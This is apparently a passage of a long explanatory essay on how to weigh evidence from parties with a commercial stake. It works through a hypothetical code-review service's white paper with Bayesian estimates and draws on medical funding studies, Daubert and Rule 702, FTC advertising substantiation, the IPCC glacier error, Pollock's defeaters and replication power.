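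In medicine, Nejstgaard and colleagues found exaggerated effects where the funder could influence the trial, but no clear exaggeration from funding alone. Funders usually can influence the trial. EQUATOR Network's *5a. Funding*, guidance on reporting trials, cites a survey of 200 trials fully funded by industry, in which the funder took part in the design of 87%, the data analysis of 73% and the reporting of 87%. According to Elliott, paying a contract laboratory to run a study changes less than it seems to, because the laboratory wants the company's next contract. He prefers a scheme in which the company pays but a public agency chooses the design and the laboratory. The company still has a stake in the result, but it loses most of its freedom to influence it.

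How much of the evidence stays hidden is the factor that authors can most easily change, by publishing more, but this helps only up to a point. *Addressing Industry-Funded Research with Criteria for Objectivity* (2022), a later paper by Elliott, concludes that transparency and reproducibility have significant limitations as tests of industry-funded work, and that effective criticism is more promising. A thousand pages of data reduce the hidden share for readers who have gone through them or know that a capable critic has. For everyone else, they mostly show that the company was willing to be checked.

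### Three versions of the white paper

The company could publish its result in three ways. In the first, it prints one paragraph on its method, as it has done so far. In the second, it releases its data, its analysis code and a full account of how it assigned programmers and counted defects. A reader who examines these and finds nothing wrong still can't tell whether the company ran other trials. In the third, the company registers the trial in advance, and an outside laboratory runs it and has the right to publish whatever it finds.

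Suppose that half of the 15 percentage points come from faults that the data would reveal and half from missing trials, and that the third version removes 90% of each. The last two columns are for the same document from a neutral author, such as a university with nothing to sell. A neutral author can also run a trial badly or leave a dull result unpublished, so its extra chance in the table is a third of the company's.

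| Version | Company: extra chance | Company: belief | Neutral author: extra chance | Neutral author: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph on method | 15% | 50% | 5% | 67% |
| Data, code and full method | 7.5% | 62% | 2.5% | 73% |
| Registered, with an outside laboratory in control | 1.5% | 75% | 0.5% | 78% |

The company profits equally in all three rows, but its commercial interest lowers trust in its claim by 17 points in the first row, 11 in the second and 3 in the third. The second row's percentage is close to the 63% for sponsored trials under the harshest reading of the medical evidence. Those trials usually name their funder and describe their method. The table's percentages are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own.

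The first row also shows how easy it is to blame money for too much of the lost trust. A single properly run trial would justify 80%, compared with 50% for the white paper. Poor documentation accounts for 13 of those 30 points, and they would be missing even if a university had published the same paragraph.

The discount is also limited. Even if every company with a useless service used its freedom and a reader could check nothing, the extra chance would be 25%, the ratio 2.7 and the belief 40%, which is still twice the prior.

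### When "they profit from it" is a fallacy

An ad hominem argument answers a claim by attacking the person who makes it. The circumstantial kind points to the person's situation, as in "you would say that, you work for them". People use it sensibly when they ignore a car dealer's opinion of a car, though logic textbooks list it as a fallacy. Whether it is a fallacy depends on what supports the claim.

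Suppose the company's engineer says that the service has found a mistake in a customer's program, and supplies an input that makes the program crash. The customer can test this, and the engineer's salary has no bearing on the result, so objecting that "you profit from this" would be a fallacy. If the engineer instead says that customers have 30% fewer defects, but shows no data, the customer has only the engineer's word. The objection is then fair, because the salary affects how much the customer should trust that word. In the calculation, the hidden share is zero in the first case and one in the second.

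By the same test, OpenAI's commercial interest was no reason to doubt its machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It would have been a reason to doubt a claim that the company's model found the proof on the first attempt, because readers would have had to take the company's word for that.

Conrad and Becker's own article is a good test, because Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association. Anyone can check their argument that biased research can come from any funder, and Becker's employer doesn't refute it. But they also say that experts are converging on the ten criteria, and they chose the five lists that show it, including an updated version of an earlier article Conrad had co-written. They explain why they left out two possible criteria, the source of funding and whether an independent body administered the money. Both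 omissions would suit chemical makers, but readers can judge the reasons given, one of which is the cost of independent administration for some 15,000 chemicals. Readers can't see whether other published lists would have shown less agreement, so it is reasonable to consider Conrad and Becker's interests when judging the claim that experts are converging.

Conrad and Becker's phrase "antithetical to science" comes with the idea that facts should speak for themselves and that the scientist is a mere accessory. Elliott replies that researchers have to collect and interpret facts, and that they routinely correct for systematic errors in their instruments, so they may as well correct for those in themselves. The comparison also shows the limits of the correction. A cook whose scale reads 100 grams too high subtracts 100 grams and doesn't throw away the flour. After weighing the flour on a good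 scale, the cook no longer needs the correction.

Even when it is fair to object that a company profits from its claim, the objection weakens only the company's own support for that claim. The same scrutiny has to apply to everyone else, including the critics.

### Rivals, critics and people with a cause

If a rival vendor publishes a trial in which the company's service did nothing, the rival gains from being believed, just as the company gains from its own paper. A reader can use the same calculation in the other direction. A negative result from a neutral tester is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely if the service is useless as if it works, which lowers a 50% belief that the service works to 17%. If the rival's hidden choices add 15 percentage points to the chance of a negative result for a service that works, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.35 = 2.7 and the belief ends at 27%, so the rival's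 trial is still useful evidence.

Rivals can get a misleading result more easily than sellers can. A trial of a useless service gives a false positive one time in twenty, but a small trial of a service that works will usually give a false negative. At 20% power, a trial misses a real effect 80% of the time, so a negative result is only 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.2, times as likely if the service is useless as if it works. That result would lower a 50% belief that the service works only to 46%. A reader of a rival's "we found no improvement" should therefore look first at the size of the trial, which is hard to hide.

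People can also have a reputation at stake. The academic who has argued for ten years that automated review is useless would lose some reputation if the service worked. If that academic writes a survey of earlier studies, there is plenty of freedom in choosing which to include, and readers seldom see which were left out. The ten years of opinions hardly matter if the academic instead runs a registered trial with public data, because that leaves little freedom to shape the result or hide evidence.

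Governments have stakes too. Elliott gives the examples of the US Department of Energy, which pays for research on whether its own sites dispose of nuclear waste safely, and the Department of Agriculture, which studies the health effects of meat and dairy products. Environmental groups may exaggerate the hazards of a chemical because of their beliefs, and labour organisations may want to find that a workplace is dangerous. Elliott thinks campaign groups are often less of a threat to research than industry or government, because they have less money to influence it and less at stake financially. But he notes that the public trusts them more, which can make their mistakes more influential.

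Non-commercial interests, such as ideology and reputation, are harder to measure than commercial ones. The EQUATOR Network notes that researchers have described undue influence by non-industry funders with a strong interest in a result, but have studied it much less than industry influence. No figure like Cochrane's 27% exists for ideology or reputation. That doesn't justify a discount of zero, but it makes the other two quantities, the author's freedom and openness, more useful, because a reader can judge them without knowing which result the author wants.

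### What readers do when they learn who paid

Experiments show that readers do lower their trust when a commercial interest is disclosed, though not in the way the calculation recommends. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs. They varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, a government agency or nobody as the funder. A highly rigorous trial roughly tripled the odds that the doctors would prescribe the drug, compared with a moderately rigorous one. Company funding lowered the odds by about a third, and by much the same amount for strong trials as for weak ones.

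Lowering trust in company-funded trials by the same amount, regardless of their design, is partly defensible. A summary can show that a trial was large and blinded but not whether the company ran four others, so some doubt should remain however good the trial looks. But doubt about the design should have shrunk as the design improved, and it didn't. The doctors also rated identical methods as less rigorous when a company had funded the trial, which is harder to defend.

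In *Comparing the clinical trial characteristics of industry-funded trials and non-industry-funded trials*, Hughes and colleagues used trials from three leading medical journals to examine how accurate preconceptions about industry-funded trials are. Lima and colleagues report that the industry trials were more often blinded and more often had their results posted on a public registry. But they were also smaller, and they more often used a placebo as the comparator and a surrogate as the main outcome. Doctors who distrust how industry trials are conducted may therefore do better to look at what the trials compared and measured.

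Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of Ghostwriting and Financial Conflicts-of-Interest Reduces the Perceived Credibility of Biomedical Research*, found that credibility ratings were 31% lower when readers knew of such conflicts. A rating is not a probability, but cutting a belief of 80% by 31% would leave 55%. The harshest reading of the medical evidence supports a belief of 53% to 63%, so the size of the reaction was not absurd.

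Disclosing a commercial interest does not always lower readers' trust. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists reading about a fictitious antipsychotic, disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they thought the trial was. They were more critical when the result was positive. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who saw drug company representatives or received company funding found it more credible. How much readers discount a claim may thus depend on their own interests as well as the author's.

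Disclosing a conflict of interest can even leave the people being advised worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who could see the jars more clearly. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Elliott explains that people who have disclosed a conflict may feel freer to be biased, and that those who hear about it struggle to decide how much to discount the advice.

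Suppose a consultant overstates the savings from a code-review service by $4,000 while hiding a commission, and by $8,000 after disclosing it. A client who subtracts $3,000 because of the disclosure ends up with an estimate that is $5,000 too high instead of $4,000. People advised in the experiment could not check the jars, so the result applies more to advice given without data than to trials with public data, where the client could correct the figure without guessing at the consultant's honesty.

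Reports often don't disclose who funded the research. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* cites a count in which 84% of Cochrane's reviews from 2016 to 2018 reported who had funded the trials they combined, up from 30% in 2010. Among other publishers' reviews the figure was 15%. The EQUATOR Network cites a study of 200 trials in which 54 reported only non-profit funding, but 26 of those 54 also had undisclosed company funding. Readers who lower their trust only when a report names a company will therefore penalise authors who disclose company funding and miss the trials that had it but didn't report it.

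## What proof do courts and public bodies demand?

Judges, advertising regulators and scientific panels regularly deal with unreviewed evidence, often from people who gain if others believe it, and they have written down what they will accept. A private reader can put off deciding what to believe about the code-review service, but a judge has to end a lawsuit, a regulator has to decide whether to bring a case, and a panel has to publish its report.

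### Expert evidence in American courts

Two families sued the drug company Merrell Dow, claiming that Bendectin, which the mothers had taken for morning sickness, had caused their children's serious birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and found none that linked the drug to birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and their own recalculations of the published data. The trial judge refused to admit the recalculations because nobody had published or peer reviewed them.

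The appeals judges agreed, applying a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, under which a scientific technique had to have general acceptance in its field. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), the justices held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that test. A trial judge must instead check that an expert's testimony is relevant and rests on reliable methods. The justices suggested several things to consider, but declined to make them a checklist:

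- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether any standards control its use
- how widely specialists accept it

The justices thought peer review made serious flaws more likely to be found, but that some sound claims are too new, too specialised or of too little interest for a journal to publish. They therefore called peer review "relevant, though not dispositive". This is consistent with the earlier estimate that passing peer review roughly doubles the odds that a paper is sound.

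The case then went back to the Ninth Circuit, whose judges complained that people with little scientific training now had to settle disputes between scientists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), they wanted more than the experts' own assurances, and gave great weight to whether an expert's opinion came from research done independently of the lawsuit. Scientists who reached a conclusion before lawyers contacted them have less room to tailor it. Such research usually has to satisfy funders and institutions too. And because only a few scientists work on any one subject, lawyers have a limited choice of experts who might agree with them.

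A lawyer who consults enough scientists will probably find one who has wrongly concluded that a harmless drug causes birth defects, so shopping for experts has the same effect as running many trials and publishing only the most favorable one.

The judges accepted that experts are paid, since few testify for free. They also made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, which exist largely to serve the courts. An expert without independent research can rely on peer review and publication. An expert with none of these must explain exactly how they reached their conclusion and cite an objective source, such as a textbook, to show that at least a recognised minority of scientists use the same method. None of the families' experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them. In more than ten years of lawsuits over the drug, none had published their work on it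 in a journal.

The test checks only whether research was independent of lawsuits, so a drug company's own trial, run years before anybody sued, would pass even though the company had a stake in the result. The closest equivalent for the code-review company is to ask why it ran its trial. Engineers who test a service to decide whether to launch it need an accurate result, while marketing staff who commission a trial for a white paper may not. The company could still choose which of its engineers' trials to publish, so a good reason for running the trial should reassure a reader more about its design than about whether other trials went unpublished.

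### Evidence that fits the claim

The families lost for a second reason, which would have applied even if their experts' methods had been sound. California law required them to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused their own children's injuries. About one baby in 1,000 is born with a limb defect without exposure to the drug. Suppose the drug raised the rate to 1.5 in 1,000. Of 100,000 exposed babies, 150 would have a defect, 100 of them even without the drug. The chance that the drug caused any one child's defect would be 50 in 150, or a third. In general, if exposure multiplies the risk by r, that chance is (r − 1)/r, which exceeds 50% only when r is above 2.

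None of the families' statisticians claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk, so the judges excluded their testimony. The judges admitted that this standard would deny compensation to some people a drug had injured, but the alternative was to compensate many people it had not injured. The same reasoning applies to products. A trial can show that a service reduces defects across a hundred customers even if no particular customer is likely to notice a difference.

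### What Rule 702 now requires

The rule on expert witnesses has changed since 1993. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a qualified expert may testify only if the side offering the testimony shows the judge that it is "more likely than not" that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
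- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The committee that drafts the rules added the words about the burden of proof in December 2023, because many judges had been leaving juries to decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly. The committee explained in its notes that the burden is to show that testimony is reliable, not that it is correct. A judge can find both sides' experts reliable even if they contradict each other, and let the jury choose between them. When the committee reviewed the cases in 2000, it found that judges seldom rejected experts.

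The code-review white paper would probably fail, because its single paragraph on method gives a judge almost no basis for assessing the data or how the company used them. The appeals judges in the Bendectin case received "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", and ruled that this was not enough.

The next step is to disregard the evidence completely, which a private reader should not do. The white paper should still raise a belief from 20% to 50%. A juror who ignores it stays at 20%, and one who treats it like a properly run trial goes to 80%, so each is wrong by 30 points. Exclusion helps only if jurors would badly overrate the evidence, or if overrating it does more harm than ignoring it. The justices accepted that judges would sometimes keep genuine discoveries from a jury, because the law must settle disputes "finally and quickly", whereas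 scientists can keep revising their conclusions. For shaky evidence that passes the test, they preferred cross-examination and opposing evidence to exclusion.

Judges may soon have to apply similar tests to AI. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes a draft Rule 707 for cases where one side offers an AI system's output without an expert to explain it. That side would have to meet the same four requirements. Under the draft's notes, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether outside evaluators can get access to it. A vendor whose contract forbids customers to publish test results would do badly on that point. The draft has no legal force, and the committee above Furman's sent it back for more study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

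### What a seller must know before advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American advertising law. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about a product before they publish it. The requirement comes from a 1972 case against the drug maker Pfizer. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) quotes the commissioners' view that buyers should not have to take an "economic gamble" to find out whether a product works. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the case, explains that an advertiser who lacks a reasonable basis breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

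A company that mentions evidence in an advertisement must have that evidence, so one that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove its claim. If the advertisement mentions no evidence, the commissioners use six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors, to decide what evidence is reasonable. The table applies these factors to two claims that the code-review company might advertise.

| Factor | "Reduces defects", sold to an office software team | "Can replace human reviewers", sold to a maker of medical devices |
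|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Performance | Performance, with safety at stake |
| Type of product | A tool alongside human reviewers | The only check on the code |
| Consequences if the claim is false | $20,000 in fees and wasted time | A $5 million recall, and possibly injured patients |
| Benefits if it is true | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of proof | One trial with ordinary teams | Larger trials, because dangerous defects are rare |
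| What experts think reasonable | Perhaps one sound trial | Probably several independent trials |

These factors make the standard of proof depend on the stakes. Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true, customers believe the advertisement, and a regulator could make the company run a trial first. A trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate stops 95% of false claims but also blocks 20% of true ones. For each office customer, it prevents an average loss of $9,500 (0.50 × 0.95 × $20,000) and forgoes an average benefit of $6,000 (0.50 × 0.20 × $60,000). The net gain is $3,500, so a $200,000 trial is worth requiring if the company would have at least 58 such customers, and a $2 million trial if it would have at least 572. For the device maker, the net gain is nearly $2.4 million, so the $2 million trial would be worth requiring for that customer alone.

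Because the cost of proof is one of the factors, a seller can satisfy the law with fairly weak evidence when proof is expensive and a false claim would do little harm. A reader therefore can't assume that a lawful advertisement is probably true. The FTC also doesn't approve advertisements in advance. Its staff ask particular companies for their evidence, usually in private, so most buyers never learn what evidence a seller had. The policy statement doesn't expressly address a company that ran ten trials and advertised the best one, although experts would be unlikely to consider it reasonable to ignore nine failures.

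Evidence that a company gathers after advertising doesn't cure the violation. The commissioners may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, since they care whether the claim is true. The date of the evidence matters to a reader mainly because a company that has already made a claim in public has a reason to keep running trials until one supports it.

### An AI detector that was 98% accurate

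In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. According to the FTC (2025), Workado claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The National Law Review quotes the agency as saying that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, no better than a coin toss.

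Suppose that the tool is equally accurate on human and AI text, and that a teacher thinks there is a 20% chance that a student used AI. If the tool were 98% accurate, as advertised, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 49 (0.98 / 0.02) and would raise that chance to 92%. At 53% accuracy, the ratio is 1.13 (0.53 / 0.47), and the chance rises only to 22%. A teacher who believed the advertisement could accuse many innocent students.

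The complaint also suggests why the numbers differed. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), Workado said it had trained the tool on blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well as AI text, but the FTC alleged that it had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. The tool may therefore have done much better on abstracts than on blog posts. If so, a figure that was accurate for one kind of text misled people who used the tool on another. The Bendectin experts' evidence had a similar flaw, because it did not fit what the families had to prove. Workado settled, so the FTC's claims remain allegations. Under the order, which the FTC has since made final, Workado can't advertise its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

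A buyer of the code-review service could ask which programming languages and kinds of defect the trial covered. The question requires no statistical skill, and the answer may show that the trial provides little evidence of how the service would perform on the buyer's own code.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, summarises climate research for governments. Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* reports that the panel stated in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and would very probably disappear by 2035 or sooner if they kept receding at that rate. The IPCC had taken this claim from an unreviewed report. Vaughan (2010) describes how *New Scientist* traced it to a 1999 interview with a scientist.

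The panel's leaders admitted in January 2010 that the paragraph contained "poorly substantiated estimates". The IPCC (2010) already required authors to review the quality and validity of every source before using it, so the error came from not applying that rule properly. The leaders stood by the report's broader conclusion, which did not depend on the date, that glaciers were losing mass and would lose it faster this century.

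The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, then reviewed the panel's procedures. Diamond (2010) quotes its figures for an earlier assessment, in which peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on the physical science of climate, 59% of those on the impacts of climate change and 36% of those on ways to limit it. A ban on unreviewed sources would have removed up to 64% of the references from the last group. The council did not recommend a ban. It concluded that unreviewed sources were often appropriate, but that the guidelines were vague and authors did not follow them. It recommended that the panel specify which kinds of source are unacceptable, enforce the rules strictly and flag unreviewed material in its reports.

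The IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures in Kampala. The version posted by the IPCC (2018) has one annex on the use of literature and another on handling possible errors. In its rules, the IPCC (2024) asks contributors to support their work as far as possible with peer-reviewed and internationally available literature, and to supply copies of any unpublished material they cite. These copies let others check sources they could not otherwise find. A reviewer with the source for the 2035 date could have asked where its writers got the date.

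Scientific American counted at least six reviews of the panel's work within a year, and none found cause to question its main conclusions. One would expect this if those conclusions rest on many separate studies, because one bad source then changes little. The 2035 date, by contrast, rested on a single source. A reader of a long company report can likewise concentrate on the claims that depend on a single unreviewed figure.

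### Who has to prove the claim

| | Federal courts | Advertising regulators | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof | The side that offers the expert | The seller | The authors who want to use a source |
| What they must show | That the expert's method is probably reliable | A reasonable basis, which depends on the stakes | That they have checked the source's quality and validity |
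| When | Before the jury hears the expert | Before the advertisement appears | Before the report includes the result |
| How interest enters | Judges ask whether the expert did the research for the lawsuit | Every seller has an interest, so the rule applies to all of them | The panel looks for conflicts among the people who write and edit its reports |
| Role of peer review | One factor among several | No fixed role; experts may expect it for some claims | Preferred, but not required |

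In all three, the people who want others to rely on a claim bear the burden of proof. They usually know how they obtained the evidence and can produce it more easily than anyone else. None of the three treats a financial interest as proof that a claim is false.

The three rules differ in whose interests they examine. SCNAT's *Review of the IPCC Assessment Procedure* reports that the InterAcademy Council recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for the IPCC's leaders, authors, review editors and staff. That policy covers the people who judge the evidence, while the other two rules cover the people who supply it. A reader may need both kinds of check, for example when a consultant who earns a commission from the code-review company summarises the company's own trials.

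The advertising rule also lets a reader infer more from a company's silence. In the earlier model of disclosure, a company that refuses to show its results gets some benefit of the doubt because it may have none. But an American advertiser should already have evidence for any objective claim it makes. If a software team asks for the evidence a company held when it first advertised fewer defects, and the company sends nothing, it is either withholding the evidence or never had any. Secrecy might excuse withholding the full data, but it hardly explains refusing to describe the trial at all.

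## What counts as adequate counter-evidence?

A reader has to weigh critics' responses as well as the company's evidence. Suppose the code-review company's white paper has raised a reader's belief in its claim from 20% to 50%. One commenter points out that nobody reviewed the paper, another says that the company sells the service, and a rival posts a trial that found no improvement. Only the rival's trial could show that the service doesn't work, and it may be too small to do so.

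### Attacking a claim or attacking its support

The philosopher John Pollock divided objections into two kinds. Rebutting evidence is a reason to think a conclusion is false. Undercutting evidence is a reason to think the support for a conclusion is weak, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of somebody who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason for believing Herbert without giving any reason to think that he is wrong, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. The listener should therefore go back to believing that all swans are white.

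Most replies to the white paper resemble Simon's.

| Reply | What it attacks | The most it can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody has peer reviewed it" | The support | Withhold the modest boost that review would have given |
| "They sell it" | The support | Justify a discount for what the reader can't check |
| "They tested a different version" | The support | Return the reader to the prior |
| "Defects would have fallen anyway" | The support | Return the reader to the prior |
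| "Our trial found no improvement" | The claim | Take the reader below the prior, if the trial was large enough |
| "Defects rose in the teams that used it" | The claim | Take the reader below the prior, and suggest harm |

The reader at 50% has already allowed for the first two replies, so lowering the belief again because of them would count them twice.

If an undercutting reply succeeds completely, the white paper has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's estimate returns to 20%. A completely discredited trial is no evidence either way, though people often treat it as proof that the product is useless.

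Some discoveries both weaken the evidence for a claim and provide evidence against it. If a critic finds that the company ran ten trials and nine failed, the published success loses its value as evidence, and the nine failures are strong evidence against the service.

A better explanation of the same data usually undercuts the claim. Suppose the company reported a 20% fall in defects and had no comparison group. It signed up teams just after a bad month, when they were most willing to try something new. If those teams had 50 defects in the bad month and normally have 40, the 20% fall would have happened without the service. The reported fall is then no evidence for the service, though the service may still help. A return to normal would not fully explain a 40% fall. Researchers can prepare for alternative explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in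 Physics* (1998), scientists who reported electric discharges in the rings of Saturn argued that faulty data transmission, lightning and dust could not have produced their readings.

Undercutting evidence needs support of its own. If Simon turns out to have confused Herbert with someone else, Herbert's testimony counts again. Similarly, if the company shows that it signed up teams at random times, the reader returns to 50%.

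Philosophers still argue about Pollock's scheme. Scott Sturgeon contends that undercutting works only in combination with people's beliefs about what their other beliefs rest on, and Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, disagrees. A customer who has run a separate trial loses little support for the claim when somebody discredits the company's trial. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that Pollock's two kinds leave out other important ways of attacking an argument. A critic might show that the company miscounted its defects. This disputes the evidence itself, but it has the same effect on a reader as undercutting.

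### What a failed replication is worth

A replication repeats a study to see whether the result recurs. Suppose that one of the code-review service finds no significant improvement. If the service works, the chance of that result is 1 minus the replication's power. If the service is useless, it is 1 minus the false-positive rate. So

likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

With a 5% false-positive rate, a failed replication changes the confidence of a reader who starts out 80% sure of a claim, and of one who starts out 50% sure, as follows.

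| Power of the replication | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from 80% | Belief, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.74 | 75% | 42% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 68% | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 46% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 30% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 17% | 5% |

A failed test with 30% power is very weak evidence against a claim. About ten independent failures with that power would count as much as one failure with 95% power, so several people trying something and seeing nothing may be weaker evidence than one large trial.

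Power depends on how large the real effect is, and published effects tend to be too large, because a small study reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be high. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 psychology studies and found effects that were, on average, half as large as the originals. According to *Replication Studies*, the team's tests had an estimated 92% power to detect effects of the original size. A test with 92% power for the published effect has only about 39% power if the real effect is half as large. A reader who is 80% confident that an effect is real, and who takes the 92% at face value, would drop to 25% after a failed replication. If the effect would be only half the published size, the reader should drop only to 72%.

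Establishing that two studies disagree is harder still. Hedges and Schauer show that a test of whether two studies found the same effect has less power than either study had to detect an effect. This is because the difference between two estimates contains the errors of both. Hedges and Schauer conclude that a single replication can't be conclusive unless both studies have unusually high power, such as 98%. If a company's trial and a critic's each have 80% power, and the service works for the company's teams but does nothing for the critic's, a test comparing the two results will detect the difference only about half the time. With 98% power in each, that rises to about 80% of the time.

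### Whether the replication was large enough

A reader who doesn't know the size of the real effect can use a method that Uri Simonsohn proposed in *Small telescopes* (2015). The title compares a study to a telescope. Suppose an astronomer reports seeing a planet through a small telescope, and a colleague with a much larger one sees nothing there. A fainter planet may still exist, but the first astronomer could not have seen it. The test uses the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication's estimate is significantly smaller than that, the original study was too small to have detected whatever effect exists.

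Suppose the company compared 20 teams that used its service with 20 that didn't, and monthly defects per team have a standard deviation of 10. That trial had a 33% chance of detecting a reduction of about 5 defects a month. A critic then tests 50 teams of each kind and measures a reduction of 1, with a 90% confidence interval from an increase of 2 to a reduction of 4. The interval excludes 5, so the company's trial was too small to provide good evidence of any effect consistent with the critic's result. The result also rebuts any claim of a large reduction, but the service might still prevent one or two defects a month. If the critic had tested only 10 teams of each kind and measured the same reduction of 1, the interval would run from an increase of 7 to a reduction of 9, which is too wide to settle anything.

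*The 90x75x50 heuristic* (Simonsohn, 2016) gives a rule for planning such a test. If the real effect is zero, a replication 2.5 times as large as the original has an 80% chance of showing that the effect is too small for the original to have detected. The chance is nearly 90% at 3.5 times the original size and, by the same reasoning, only about 45% at the original size.

Simonsohn criticised a plan to repeat 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers intended to base each replication's sample size on the original estimate of the effect, and to run a second, larger replication if the first failed. Because original estimates are noisy, the sample sizes would be too. For a typical original study with 50 people in each group, the first replication would average 133 people per group, with a standard deviation of 50. If the original result was a fluke, the replications would use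 about 12 times as many people as the original. Few critics could afford to spend 12 times as much as a company each time it published a fluke.

### What makes a counter-test fair

Even a large test is inadequate if it doesn't test the claim the company made. A trial showing that the service doesn't speed up programmers, for example, doesn't refute a claim about defects. The critic also has to test the same version, because a failure of last year's release is weak evidence about this year's. For an AI model, the host should be the same too, since changing the host can change the score as much as changing the model would. Finally, the claim has to cover the test conditions. A trial at a bank is a fair test of a claim that the service helps any software team, even if the company tested only start-ups, but not of a claim limited to start-ups.

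The testers also have to use the service competently and choose which outcome to measure before they start. Otherwise a critic can cherry-pick results just as a seller can, for example by measuring ten things and publishing only the one that didn't improve.

A reader can include doubts about a trial's fairness in the calculation. Suppose a trial with 95% power finds no effect, but the reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the critic set up the service wrongly, so that it could not have had an effect. If the service works, the chance of a failed trial is then about 27% (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 95%) instead of 5%.

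| Chance that the critic set it up wrongly | Belief after the failed trial, from 80% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 68% |

Even a small chance that a test was done incorrectly matters when the test is otherwise strong. A critic with a large trial may therefore strengthen their case more by showing that the set-up was right than by adding more teams.

### When each side says the other did it wrong

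The company can always reply that the critic used the service badly. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who faced the same problem. Joseph Weber had reported detecting gravitational waves, ripples in space that moving masses produce, and six other experiments found none. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, argues that repeating such an experiment could not by itself settle the matter. Running a detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether somebody ran it properly is to see whether it gave the right result, which is what the two sides disagree about. Weber and his critics could each blame the other's result on incompetence. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He thinks negative results alone did not end Weber's claim, and that certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree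 on which experiments were competent.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that physicists had good reasons to believe the critics. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. They fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, which neither Weber nor critics using his method of analysis could do. They also used his method on their own data and found no waves. Weber admitted a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors, and he once reported matches in data that the detectors had recorded four hours apart.

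Collins answers that the pulses need not have settled the dispute, because Weber could have argued that they didn't behave like gravitational waves. He adds that he never said that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. His point about the pulses is fair in principle, but each such argument gives the defender more to explain. Anyone who says that the waves differ from every known pulse has to explain why a detector would respond to the waves and miss the pulses.

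The regress breaks when both sides accept a test of skill that doesn't depend on the disputed result. Such a test is often easy to find. Franklin notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that when Collins studied people building lasers, everyone could tell whether a laser was working. Testing gravitational wave detectors was much harder because nobody had ever detected a gravitational wave. Later teams tested themselves by secretly adding fake signals to their data and checking whether their colleagues found them, though Collins reports that the scientists still had to agree about what those signals meant.

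The critic of the code-review service can run a similar check before the trial. The critic collects mistakes that other programmers have made and fixed, slips 100 of them into the code, and counts how many the service flags. If the service flags as many as the company says it should, the critic has set it up properly, and the company can't easily blame the critic if defects then don't fall. The company might object that old mistakes differ from new ones, but that would be harder to argue if it had chosen the 100 mistakes itself. The company could also approve the critic's set-up in writing before anybody sees a result.

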